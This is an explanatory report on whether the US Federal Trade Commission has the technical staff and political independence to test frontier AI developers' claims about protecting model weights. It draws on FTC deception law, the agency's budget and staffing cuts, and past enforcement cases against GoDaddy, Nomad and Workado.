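# Can the US Federal Trade Commission credibly judge AI developers' security claims? Its technical staff and its independence from the president

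## What is the FTC, and what kinds of AI security claims might it have to judge?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that enforces consumer protection law and, together with the Department of Justice, antitrust law. Congress created it in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 added the power to stop companies from deceiving the public or treating it unfairly. The agency now has duties under more than 80 laws, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. None of these laws requires an AI developer to get the FTC's approval before releasing a model. The FTC's authority over AI developers comes mainly from the 1938 power, which lets it act against a company that tells the public something false about its product.

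Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They publish many statements about how they guard customer data, their internal systems and above all their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These statements are security claims, and some are much harder to check than others.

### The commissioners and the staff

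Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, the president appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A full Commission therefore always had at least two members from outside its largest party, who could vote against a case or publish a dissent. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and for most of the agency's history the president could dismiss them only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In April 2026 the FTC listed only two commissioners, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

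Staff investigate companies, and the commissioners vote on whether to sue or accept a settlement. The Bureau of Consumer Protection brings the deception cases, and its Division of Privacy and Identity Protection handles privacy and data security, so a case about a false AI security claim would most naturally start there. Economists, the general counsel's lawyers and the Office of Technology, a unit of technical specialists set up in 2023, support the bureaus. Cases about AI security compete with other work for all these people's time. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to a Senate committee lists privacy and data security among its consumer protection priorities, along with fraud, subscriptions that are hard to notice, event tickets and children's safety online.

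### Deception

The ban itself is in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its wording, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and goes no further in explaining what "deceptive" means. The working definition comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a committee of the House of Representatives, over the dissent of two commissioners. It has three elements:

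- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation can be express or implied.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose to buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to show that a claim actually deceived anyone or that the company meant to deceive. A developer can therefore break the law by making a false security claim that it sincerely believes.

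The reasonable consumer standard protects companies from being judged by silly readings of their claims. The letter quotes an older decision, which says that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it deceives nobody. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Many of a frontier developer's customers are businesses with their own security teams. These customers will not take "secure" to mean "impossible to break into", but they will attach an exact meaning to a technical phrase that most of the public would skip.

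The FTC also generally leaves alone honest opinion and obvious exaggeration, known as puffery. But it rejected the defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. It can also act against an opinion if the company does not honestly hold it, or if the audience reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. "World-class security" would probably count as puffery, whereas "two people must approve every access to our weights" is a factual claim.

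Materiality is the part of the FTC's deception test that fits AI security claims least well. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the reasoning, borrowed from the Supreme Court, that a business would not bother to promote something its customers do not care about. But companies now make some security claims because a statute requires them to, which does not show that customers care about them. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic presents its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of model weights, as its response to that law. The FTC's reasoning fits Anthropic's older safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, better because that policy remains voluntary. The FTC could also rely on its practice of treating claims that significantly involve safety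 as material.

It is disputed whether a safety framework counts as a representation to consumers, and the question here is what would follow if it does. The FTC's authority over deceptive statements covers only commercial speech, as the FTC (2016) noted in a policy statement on advertising, and a long technical document written largely for regulators and researchers does not look much like an advertisement. However, Anthropic (2026) introduces its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, by saying that "policymakers and customers should be aware of where AI safety practices are headed", which suggests that the roadmap is meant partly for customers.

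### Substantiation

A company can also break the law by making a factual claim without having evidence for it at the time. This required evidence is called substantiation. According to the FTC's policy statement (1984), anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. If they don't, the implied statement is false, and evidence found later does not cure the violation, though the FTC will often decline to sue if the claim proves true.

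The amount of evidence a company needs depends on its claim. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If a claim mentions no particular support, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The theft of model weights could have grave consequences, which is a reason to demand a lot of proof, but hiring people who can imitate a government's hackers is expensive, which is a reason to demand less. The FTC's decision would then depend largely on what experts consider reasonable, so it would need to employ such experts or know whom to ask.

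The FTC begins collecting this evidence with an informal letter or, if necessary, a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request, much like a subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. The agency expected that such inquiries would rarely become public before they ended.

### Model weights

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, money and skilled work. It produces a set of files called the model's weights, which Anthropic describes as "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability". Anyone who copies those files can run the model without paying to train it.

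A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because many of them sit outside the model. Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and on controls over who may use the model without them. Neither exists on a thief's own computers, and someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For this reason, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats theft of the weights, alongside misuse of the company's products, as a way a model could end up helping people make chemical or biological weapons. A court order cannot undo the theft once copies have spread. In its June 2026 proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) put unauthorised copying of weights first in its definition of a critical safety incident.

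### Process, level and outcome claims

Published safety frameworks are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have issued one, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such documents contain three kinds of security claims, and Anthropic's current pages include an example of each.

A process claim has the form "we do X". For example, in an October 2026 update to its roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it had "rolled out signing on all of our internal token traffic". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and produces, and signing attaches a cryptographic mark to them so that later tampering can be detected. To disprove Anthropic's claim, an investigator would need the company's configuration files and logs, and testimony from the engineers who run the systems. A single internal service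 that sent unsigned tokens at the time would contradict the word "all". The investigator would have to know where to look, but the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the company has it.

A developer may have the information needed to check a security claim without realizing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had to publish a safety report correcting an earlier one. The bioweapon filters guard against misuse, not the theft of model weights, and nobody took any weights in a related incident on the same platforms. Still, the episode is good evidence that a developer can be mistaken about whether its own safeguards are running.

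It also matters whether a claim describes current practice or future plans. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) history of its scaling policy lists controls that the company planned to adopt, including a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic called the list non-binding. The absence of that rule in 2024 would not have made the entry false. To challenge a statement of plans, the FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to carry them out, and it would have to look for that evidence in emails and budgets rather than server logs.

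A level claim has the form "we meet standard Y". For example, Anthropic's roadmap describes its most powerful models as "safeguarded with ASL-3 protections" (ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3). To disprove a level claim, the FTC would need the text of the standard as it stood on the day of the claim, and would have to compare each requirement with what the company had in place. Part of this is easy if the standard has an outside owner. Independent auditors issue certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, so a company that falsely claims to be certified has no certificate to show.

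Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 security standard, decides whether it has met it, and can change it. On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the same month that the company was putting the standard into effect. The claim to meet ASL-3 was therefore easier to satisfy at the end of May than at the start. Anthropic published the amendment, but a customer who remembered the older definition would have thought the claim covered more than it did.

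Developers can also mention a demanding standard without claiming to meet it. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a high level on the research institute RAND's security scale, once models pass certain capability thresholds. It adds that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so this recommendation contains no promise for the FTC to enforce.

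An outcome claim has the form "we can resist attacker Z". The nearest current example is the goal in Anthropic's roadmap of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company's records cannot settle such a claim, because its truth depends on what other people can do. Only an actual theft, or a test in which people as skilled as the attackers in question got through, could disprove it. The absence of any known theft proves little, because good intruders leave few traces and a weak system may never have been seriously attacked.

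The wording makes the task even harder. An edition of Anthropic's policy that has since lapsed described the test as protection against "non-state attackers", which is more specific than "most attackers". Most people who try to break into computers have modest skills, so a company could keep out most of them and still have its weights stolen by the few skilled ones. Anthropic also introduces the sentence with "we hope and expect" and warns that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Under the 1983 letter, the FTC would have to show that the company did not honestly hold that hope, or that customers reasonably took it as a statement of fact.

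Some of these three kinds of claim can be true while others are false. For example, every process claim on a company's page may be accurate, and its systems may meet the standard it names, but a skilled attacker could still copy the weights.

### Technical capacity and political independence

Technical capacity means the people, tools, access and money needed to establish whether a security claim is true. How much is needed depends on the kind of claim. One competent engineer, backed by a civil investigative demand, might disprove a process claim, while an outcome claim about skilled attackers could require a team that few governments have. Political independence, which matters as much for easy claims as for hard ones, means the freedom to open, pursue, settle or drop a case regardless of what the president wants.

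A hypothetical national bridge inspectorate shows why an agency needs both technical staff and independence to make credible judgments. It has forty engineers, ultrasound equipment and the right to enter any site, but the transport minister can dismiss its director at any time. When its engineers find a crack in a bridge that the minister opened last year, the director withholds the report. If the director instead had a secure ten-year term, but three lawyers with a camera replaced the engineers, the inspectorate would be free to publish its findings but its staff would be unable to find the crack.

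## How many technologists does the FTC have, and what has happened to its staff and budget?

The FTC had about 10 technologists in February 2023, the date of the last public count, and planned to employ around 22. Since then it has dismissed some of its technical staff, about 250 employees of all kinds have left in one year, and Congress has cut its budget by a tenth. The FTC publishes no current headcount for its Office of Technology, so outsiders have to estimate its technical capacity from budgets, job announcements and a few news reports.

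The FTC uses "technologist" to mean a specialist, such as a software engineer or data scientist, who works with lawyers on cases and policy. The agency employs more than a thousand people, so even 22 technologists would be about 2% of its staff.

### Before the Office of Technology

In the 1930s the FTC relied on other agencies for scientific expertise. Radio had brought a wave of dubious advertising, and the FTC set up a Special Board of Investigation to study transcripts of it. When someone complained about an advertisement, staff asked for samples and formulas of the product and consulted bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Public Health Service, according to *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC's 2023 post announcing the Office of Technology. This meant the FTC didn't need its own doctors to look into medical claims, such as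 one company's claim that its heating pad produced a magnetic field that cured rheumatism.

The FTC first hired a chief technologist during the Obama administration, to advise on policy about new technology, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Other technical staff worked inside the bureaus, including some in the Bureau of Consumer Protection's Office of Technology, Research and Investigation. Justin Brookman, a former policy director of that office, said in Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* that the FTC had struggled for years to hire technologists and that "they don't have enough anything". The agency's top technologist, Erie Meyer, had just left, less than a year after joining. Brookman worked for Consumer Reports, a consumer group with reason to want a larger FTC, but the count of about 10 technologists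 in 2023 supports his account.

### The Office of Technology

The commissioners voted 4–0 in February 2023 to create the Office of Technology, a central team that works for both the consumer protection and antitrust bureaus. Stephanie Nguyen, already the FTC's chief technology officer, became head of the office. Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office* reported a plan to go from 10 technologists to around 22, and Nguyen gave a figure of about 12 new hires in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*.

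Nguyen argued that the FTC could no longer look for experts one case at a time, because so many cases now raised technical questions. Tejas Narechania, who directs a centre for law and technology at Berkeley, told Popular Science that an agency without its own experts has to rely on the companies it is investigating for information. That danger is greater with frontier developers than with most companies, because few people outside them have ever had to protect the weights of a frontier model.

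The FTC wanted experts in data security, software engineering, data science, digital markets, AI, machine learning and user interface design. An even split of 22 people across those seven fields would have put about three in each. The FTC wrote that by January 2025 the Office also employed privacy engineers, researchers who study how people use products, and investigative journalists.

That mix suits the agency's usual cases. Someone who studies screen design can show how a company tricked people into a subscription, but would be little help in finding out whether an intruder could copy a model's weights. The technologists had some security experience. Before the Office opened, they had published a warning about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and helped the agency write orders that made companies adopt phishing-resistant login methods. That experience is in ordinary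 corporate security, and is more useful for checking a process claim than an outcome claim about highly skilled attackers.

### What technologists do in a case

The FTC made investigations and lawsuits the top priority of its Office of Technology. Orrick's *FTC launches Office of Technology* (2023) quotes the agency as saying this work includes "helping to develop appropriate investigative techniques" and also lists analysing data and documents. Engadget also expected the technologists to improve the wording of subpoenas and settlements. Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists*, a guide for state enforcers, describes similar tasks, from scoping a case to drafting remedies.

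Suppose a developer states that two people must approve every access to its model weights. A lawyer working alone might demand the company's access policy and find the rule written there. A technologist would ask for a list of every account that can read the files, a log of each time an account did so, and the approvals for each entry. The technologist would also know that the machines that answer customers' requests hold copies of the weights, and would ask whether the rule covers those copies.

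If the logs run to millions of lines, somebody has to write a program to find the entries without two approvals, and somebody has to judge whether the company's explanation for them makes sense. If the company settles, a technologist can help word its new duties so that it cannot satisfy them with paperwork alone.

One or two good security engineers could do all this, with help from colleagues who are used to handling large amounts of data. For process claims, the size of the Office therefore matters less than whether it still employs those engineers.

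They would also have other work, because the Office advises the commissioners and staff on policy and research as well as on cases. Under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025, the FTC's technology work included a study of investments and partnerships in generative AI, an inquiry into cloud computing, a public summit on AI, and large antitrust cases such as the one against Amazon.

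### The Office since January 2025

Jake Denton succeeded Nguyen, announcing his appointment in February 2025. Denton had graduated from university in 2021 and had researched technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By 5 December Ian Mason was the Office's acting head, according to the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), making him its third head within a year. An office without a permanent head usually finds it harder to recruit people or argue for money.

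On Friday 28 February 2025 the FTC dismissed about a dozen employees. Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* reports dismissals in the Bureau of Competition, the Bureau of Consumer Protection, the Office of Public Affairs and the Office of Technology, but gives no number for each. If the other three units each lost at least one person, the Office of Technology lost at most about nine, and probably far fewer.

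The people dismissed were probationary employees, according to PYMNTS's *Antitrust Staff Among Those Laid Off in FTC Workforce Reduction* (2025), which drew on reporting by The Verge. They are mostly recent hires and have little protection against dismissal. An office that was barely two years old and had been recruiting probably had a higher proportion of probationary staff than the rest of the agency.

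Far more people left through the government's deferred resignation programme, which let employees who agreed to quit stay on the payroll for a time without working. Weingarten (2026), in *At what cost?*, reported that the FTC lost more than 100 employees this way in 2025 and spent $7.6 million on salaries for staff it had idled. The FTC Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, counted about 250 departures of all kinds in fiscal 2025, nearly double the yearly average. Its *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) says many of these people held critical roles, but does not break the total down by profession.

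The Office's web page is a poor guide to who still works there. It describes specialists in security engineering, AI and machine learning, and invites applications. But it also refers to the "onboarding of technologists" as a future step, as if the Office had just opened, so the FTC may not have revised the description since 2023.

Small signs also suggest that the current leadership gives the Office of Technology less prominence. In April 2026 the FTC told the Senate that four components carry out its work, the three bureaus and the Office of Policy Planning, which leaves out the Office of Technology. The agency barely mentions the Office now, though under Khan the FTC presented it as one of its main achievements. This does not show that the Office has shrunk, since it has always supported other units' cases.

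Some technical people work elsewhere in the agency. The Litigation Technology and Analysis unit has 38 positions in the 2027 budget request. In a staff report on building technical capacity, the FTC thanked members of that unit, the privacy division and the Bureau of Economics for their part in the work. These staff could help with a security investigation, particularly in handling evidence, but none of their units exists mainly to test a company's defences.

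### The agency's budget and staff

The FTC created its Office of Technology during a period of growth that ended before President Trump returned to office. The agency's appropriation, the amount Congress lets it spend each year, rose from $310 million in 2019 to $430 million in 2023, and it hired about 175 people. In 2024 Congress cut the appropriation by 1%, and the FTC got no extra money to cover a 5.2% pay rise for federal employees. The agency entered 2025 with more staff than it could easily afford.

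The table gives staff numbers in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. The federal fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 (requested) |
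| 2027 | $426.7 million (requested) | 1,183 (requested) |

FTE fell by only 67 between 2024 and 2025, despite 250 departures, because FTE measures work over the whole year. A person who left in June still counts as about two thirds of an FTE. The full effect of the 2025 departures will only appear in the 2026 figures.

Hiring had also nearly stopped. The FTC hired three attorneys between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of September. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* describes 1,100 FTE as 15% below the number of staff on 20 January 2025, which implies the agency had nearly 1,300 people then. If most of the 250 left after that date, the FTC had probably shrunk to around 1,100 by the autumn, before Congress passed the lower budget.

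That budget became law in February 2026. Congress gave the FTC the $383.6 million that Chairman Ferguson had requested the previous May, and told it to spend at least $10 million on the Take It Down Act. This 2025 law gives online platforms 48 hours after a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Without that $10 million, the FTC has $373.6 million, 12% less than it had in 2025. The FTC had planned to use $4 million of the reserved money for 19 staff and $6 million for systems to store sensitive evidence, so the shrinking agency's first new posts went to work unrelated to AI security.

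The FTC's appropriations do not expire at the end of the year, and it carried $62 million of uncommitted funds into fiscal 2026, more than the $42.1 million that Congress had cut. This money could soften the cut, but the FTC can spend it only once, so it is a risky way to pay permanent staff.

The agency also won a $14.6 million grant to build a data analysis system from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The inspector general lists this among the FTC's efforts to control the cost of expert witnesses. The agency needed the system for its cases generally, because its own servers could no longer handle the volume of evidence it collected, which was growing by about 15% a year. Better equipment would help an investigator search millions of log entries for unapproved access to model weights, but the investigator would still have to know which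 logs to demand.

In the FTC's 2027 budget request, fees from merger notifications and telemarketers cover 71% of the budget, but Congress limits how much of that income the agency may spend. In 2025, the limit kept it from spending $8 million it had collected. More merger notifications therefore do not automatically pay for more engineers.

### The 2027 request and recent hiring

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* assigns 71 full-time equivalents (FTE) and $17.9 million to privacy and identity protection, the work of the division most likely to handle a false AI security claim. It does not list the Office of Technology separately. The office's staff presumably fall under "support", which accounts for 294 FTE across the consumer protection and competition budgets.

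According to a footnote, the "2026" column uses the 2025 funding level, which was the baseline for the request, although Congress had since enacted the lower amount. The privacy division's figure of 71 in both the 2026 and 2027 columns therefore doesn't show that the division avoided cuts.

The staff totals in that column are older still. The previous year's request had already used 583 FTE for consumer protection and 600 for competition as its figures for 2025. Those add up to 1,183, but the agency's actual total that year was 1,225. The 71 is therefore a planning figure, and the division's real size could be higher or lower. If the division shrank by the same proportion as consumer protection staffing in the FTC's 2026 request, it would have about 67 FTE. Both numbers include everyone in the division, whether or not they have technical skills.

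The FTC resumed recruiting in September 2025, advertising for attorneys, paralegals and statisticians. By late February 2026 one attorney had started, and the agency was working to bring in 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. The inspector general's account of this hiring mentions no technologists. Statisticians could help analyse a company's records, but they are not trained to find weaknesses in its security.

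In June Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he still needed economists, lawyers and paralegals. At about the same time, the law firm Steptoe noted that the agency was recruiting attorneys for its merger divisions. The FTC's chief information officer reportedly resigned in July, after his office had lost several of the senior people who protect the agency's own systems (Bennet, 2026).

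Congress appears not to have settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its final five funding bills for the year on 16 November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began. According to a headline on the web page with the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), the House had sent the president a bill to avert an October shutdown, so agencies are probably running on temporary funding. Such bills usually hold spending near the previous year's level, which would give the FTC about $383.6 million instead of the $426.7 million it wants.

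### Lost capacity or a return to normal?

Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that a smaller FTC, with $383.6 million and 1,100 FTE, could still carry out its mission. The agency's history gives this some support, since it did the same two jobs, consumer protection and antitrust, with between 1,100 and 1,160 FTE from 2010 to 2019. On this view, the cuts only reverse the unusual growth of the early 2020s.

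That comparison makes the smaller agency look better staffed than it is, though. Of the 1,100 FTE, 19 were for the Take It Down Act. The other 1,081 were fewer than the FTC had in any year of the 2010s. Cases have also become more demanding. Ferguson told MLex that even seemingly relatively straightforward cases now involve "terabytes and terabytes of data", and that consumer protection cases that used to be cheap now need experts.

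Ferguson requested 1,183 FTE ten months after requesting 1,100, and defended the increase to MLex by saying, "I just need the bodies". He took the lower figure as a sign that Republicans were unhappy with the FTC they had inherited, and the higher one as a sign that the administration liked what the agency was now doing. If he is right, the 1,100 figure was not mainly an estimate of how many people the work requires.

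Even if 1,100 people are enough for the FTC's traditional work, its staffing in the 2010s is a poor model for judging AI security claims. The agency had no Office of Technology then and, according to Brookman, far too few technologists. If it returned to that staffing, it could have enough lawyers to bring a case against a frontier developer but nobody who could read the developer's logs.

But a smaller FTC need not have fewer technologists. The 2027 request is about $239,000 per FTE. At that rate, 12 more technologists, the number Nguyen set out to hire in 2023, would cost about $2.9 million a year, or 0.7% of the budget. Experienced security engineers may expect higher pay than the average, and Brookman's remarks suggest that the FTC would have trouble finding them at any salary it can offer. But the agency could afford to look for them even on its 2026 budget, and since the cuts it is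 only known to have recruited for other professions.

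## How does the FTC prove that a security claim is false?

The FTC usually proves that a security claim is false by showing that the company lacked ordinary safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own records, often from its investigation of a breach. The FTC cited no test of its own in any of the three recent complaints discussed below, against GoDaddy, Illusory Systems and Workado.

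### How an investigation begins

Consumers seldom know how their data leaked, so their complaints rarely start these cases. In a report to Congress on ransomware, the FTC (2026) wrote that it often learns about breaches from the media or from the companies themselves. *If the FTC comes to call* (Dissent, 2015) reproduces a post in which Mark Eichorn, an FTC official, wrote that investigations can also follow complaints from other companies or requests from Congress. At this stage the technical knowledge comes from outside the agency, because an intruder has found a weakness and a journalist or the company has described it.

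Eichorn also wrote that when the FTC asks about the harm from a breach, it is concerned with consumers' information, not a company's trade secrets. Model weights are trade secrets. His remark is more than a decade old and does not rule out a deception case about weights, but it suggests the FTC has had little practice with the questions such a case would raise.

### Collecting and judging the evidence

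If public information and informal contact are not enough, staff can ask for a civil investigative demand. Only the commissioners can issue one, and they often modify what staff propose, according to the National Law Review. Commissioners who do not want a case can decline to sign, so their political independence matters even before the FTC has seen any log files.

The company must meet FTC staff within 14 days and bring someone who understands its record systems. There it can suggest ways to narrow the demand, which saves both sides time if FTC staff know which records matter. If they don't, they may agree to give up the logs they need most. The company must also stop any routine deletion of relevant files, as the FTC explains in its advice to businesses.

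The FTC can demand physical objects as well as documents and testimony, according to its own description of its powers (FTC, 2025). That description does not mention any power to try breaking into a company's live systems. Staff typically ask for audits, risk assessments, the security plan and training materials, and they interview employees. After a breach, they also ask what happened and which protections were in place. Much of the answer may be in a forensic report, which specialists write after examining the affected machines. The company and its contractors therefore supply most of the technical facts.

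Once it has the facts, the FTC asks whether the company's security was reasonable given the sensitivity and volume of the consumer data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of available tools. It does not require perfect security, and a breach does not by itself prove a violation. To apply this standard, staff have to know what similar companies do and what the security tools the company didn't use would have cost. They can ask the agency's own technologists or hire an outside expert.

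Outside experts are expensive. The FTC Office of Inspector General first listed their cost among the agency's main management problems in 2018 and has since audited the spending twice. The FTC now makes case teams draw up budgets and justify hiring an outside expert instead of using an in-house one. It has also used its own experts more, but the inspector general's example is 18 cases in the Bureau of Competition, which handles antitrust. This saves money only when the FTC already employs someone with the right skills, and for a case about model weights it might have nobody suitable and would have to pay for an outside expert.

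About 70% of investigations end without a case, according to Maureen Ohlhausen, then a commissioner, as reported in Threatpost's *FTC Closes 70 Percent of Data Breach Investigations, Weighing PCI-DSS Standard*. In an example from FTC staff, an insider accuses a company of careless data disposal, and the company then produces credible evidence that it disposes of data properly. Judging whether such evidence is credible can take as much technical skill as proving a violation. Because investigations are normally confidential, nobody outside the FTC would notice if it had accepted a bad explanation.

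### The vote, and settlement or trial

When staff think they have a case, the Bureau of Consumer Protection usually shows the company a draft complaint and negotiates. The commissioners can issue the complaint if they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, a much lower standard than proof at trial. If the company settles, it accepts a consent order, typically without admitting or denying the allegations, and the public gets 30 days to comment before the order becomes final.

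A company that refuses to settle can face a trial before an administrative law judge who works at the FTC. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. By 2016 the FTC had litigated only two data-breach cases and settled more than 50, according to the law firm AGG's *Defending a Data Breach Investigation by the Federal Trade Commission*.

The FTC's technical evidence has therefore rarely been tested under cross-examination. It has only had to be strong enough that companies preferred to settle, as GoDaddy, Illusory Systems and Workado did. A frontier developer has more money than most of these companies and employs engineers who could find the flaws in a weak complaint.

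### GoDaddy

GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, advertised "award-winning security" and a team that watched customers' sites around the clock. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, between 2019 and 2022 intruders repeatedly got into GoDaddy's shared hosting service, where many small businesses' sites run on the same servers. The commissioners approved the case 5–0 in January 2025, with a partial dissent, and the commission, under new leadership, made the order final in May.

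The FTC argued that GoDaddy's slogans together implied one factual claim, that the company used "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep intruders out. It did not try to disprove each slogan separately. Any serious gap in GoDaddy's security then counted as evidence that the claim was false. The FTC could treat a frontier developer's broad assurance about the security of its model weights in the same way, provided customers reasonably took it as a statement of fact.

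The complaint lists nine failures. The FTC has not disclosed who found each one, so the last column is an estimate.

| Alleged failure | Evidence | Could a lawyer with a checklist have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete inventory of equipment | In September 2020 the main database covered about 15,000 of some 450,000 devices | Yes |
| Poor handling of software updates | In autumn 2019, 30,000 servers ran operating systems past the end of their normal support | Yes |
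| Poor risk assessment | Since 2015, testers had tried to break into each part of the service only once | Yes |
| Poor logging | GoDaddy kept some logs for seven days or not at all | Yes |
| Poor monitoring | No automatic alerts until spring 2020, and no check for altered system files | Partly |
| Weak login method for employees | Passwords instead of cryptographic keys or certificates | Yes |
| No multi-factor authentication | Administrators needed only a password until after a breach in 2020 | Yes |
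| Poor separation of networks | Special servers connected shared hosting to machines that customers maintained themselves | No |
| Insecure access to customer data | An internal tool, reachable from the internet, handled passwords and encryption keys without standard protections | No |

A lawyer can establish many of these by comparing a company's rules with its practice. GoDaddy's policy was to keep logs for at least a year, so keeping one for only seven days broke its own rule. Poor logs usually make investigations harder, and GoDaddy itself could not work out how the first intruder got in, but the FTC could make the missing logs one of its charges.

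Monitoring is harder to judge because a company that lacks one tool may have another that does the same job. The FTC anticipated that defence in its case against GoDaddy, and whoever wrote the allegations knew what the substitutes were. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy did not regularly search its network for hidden intruders, had set up no decoy servers to attract them, and only began installing another common detection tool in October 2022.

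A checklist would probably miss the two failures that helped the intruders most. In October 2019 someone apparently entered through a poorly maintained customer machine and crossed into shared hosting over the connecting servers. In November 2021 an intruder used the internal tool to request data on 1.2 million customers. GoDaddy's penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, had found neither weakness.

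The FTC could describe these weaknesses largely because the attacks had led GoDaddy to investigate. The company's security team found that more than a third of its 254 connecting servers ran software with known flaws. An outside firm, hired in 2020, found that the intruder had replaced files on about 45,000 servers with versions that recorded customers' logins. By then, the intruder had been inside the company's systems for six months without setting off an alarm.

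A frontier developer that had never detected a theft would have no such findings to hand over. The FTC would need an engineer to read the developer's diagrams and configuration files and spot an insecure connection between two networks.

### Illusory Systems

Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, ran a "bridge" for moving digital assets between blockchains, the shared ledgers that record who owns them. The bridge locked a user's assets on one blockchain and issued equivalent ones on another, so it held a large pool of users' assets. Nomad called itself "security-first", and its social media account quoted the chief executive as saying, "We're secure... period".

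In June 2022 the company released new code that let people withdraw assets without authorisation. On 1 August attackers began exploiting the flaw, and hundreds of near-identical withdrawals followed as word of the method spread. Within hours the attackers had emptied the bridge of about $186 million, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Illusory Systems. Some people who had taken money to keep it from thieves returned it, but users still lost more than $100 million.

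The FTC alleged six failures. The company:

- did not test its code adequately before release
- had no clear process for handling reports of security flaws
- had no written security plan or adequate plan for responding to an attack
- employed too few people to handle security
- had no adequate system for spotting unusual transactions, and learned of the attack from a social media user
- had no "circuit breaker" to halt the bridge when something looked wrong

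A lawyer could have found the last five by asking for a document, a staff list or a description of the system. The lawyer would have needed to know that a bridge should have a circuit breaker, but Nomad itself had mocked, in its marketing, the idea of letting $100 million leave in one transaction without one.

Testing is harder to judge. Illusory's tests mostly checked that the code accepted valid messages and did not cover certain invalid messages that it should have refused. Somebody had to read the tests to find that gap, and the FTC relied on an analysis done after the theft. The faulty code had also come from an attempt to fix problems raised in a security audit, so checking only whether the company had commissioned an audit would have been falsely reassuring.

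But even here a lawyer could have made a lot of progress by reading internal messages. Months before the theft, an engineer had warned the chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing. Another was disappointed that a manual process had been neglected, because "we're supposed to be a security first company". The chief operating officer, discussing a customer's lost funds, wrote that "there are no guarantees of safety". Similar messages from a frontier developer's engineers would be powerful evidence, and FTC lawyers know how to look for them.

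The FTC also narrowed the claim it had to disprove, as it had with GoDaddy. It treated Nomad's statements as a claim to follow secure methods of developing software, which the untested code contradicted, so it did not have to show that a bridge can never be secure. Explaining exactly how the flaw worked would take a specialist, but the charge did not depend on that explanation.

### Workado

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98.3% accurate. The tool used a free online model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained on academic abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT. Workado marketed the tool mainly for advertising copy and other everyday writing, and for text from several other AI models, but did not test it on either kind of text.

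The FTC based its case on the students' own published test results. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the model's best accuracy on a mix of non-academic texts by humans and AI was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

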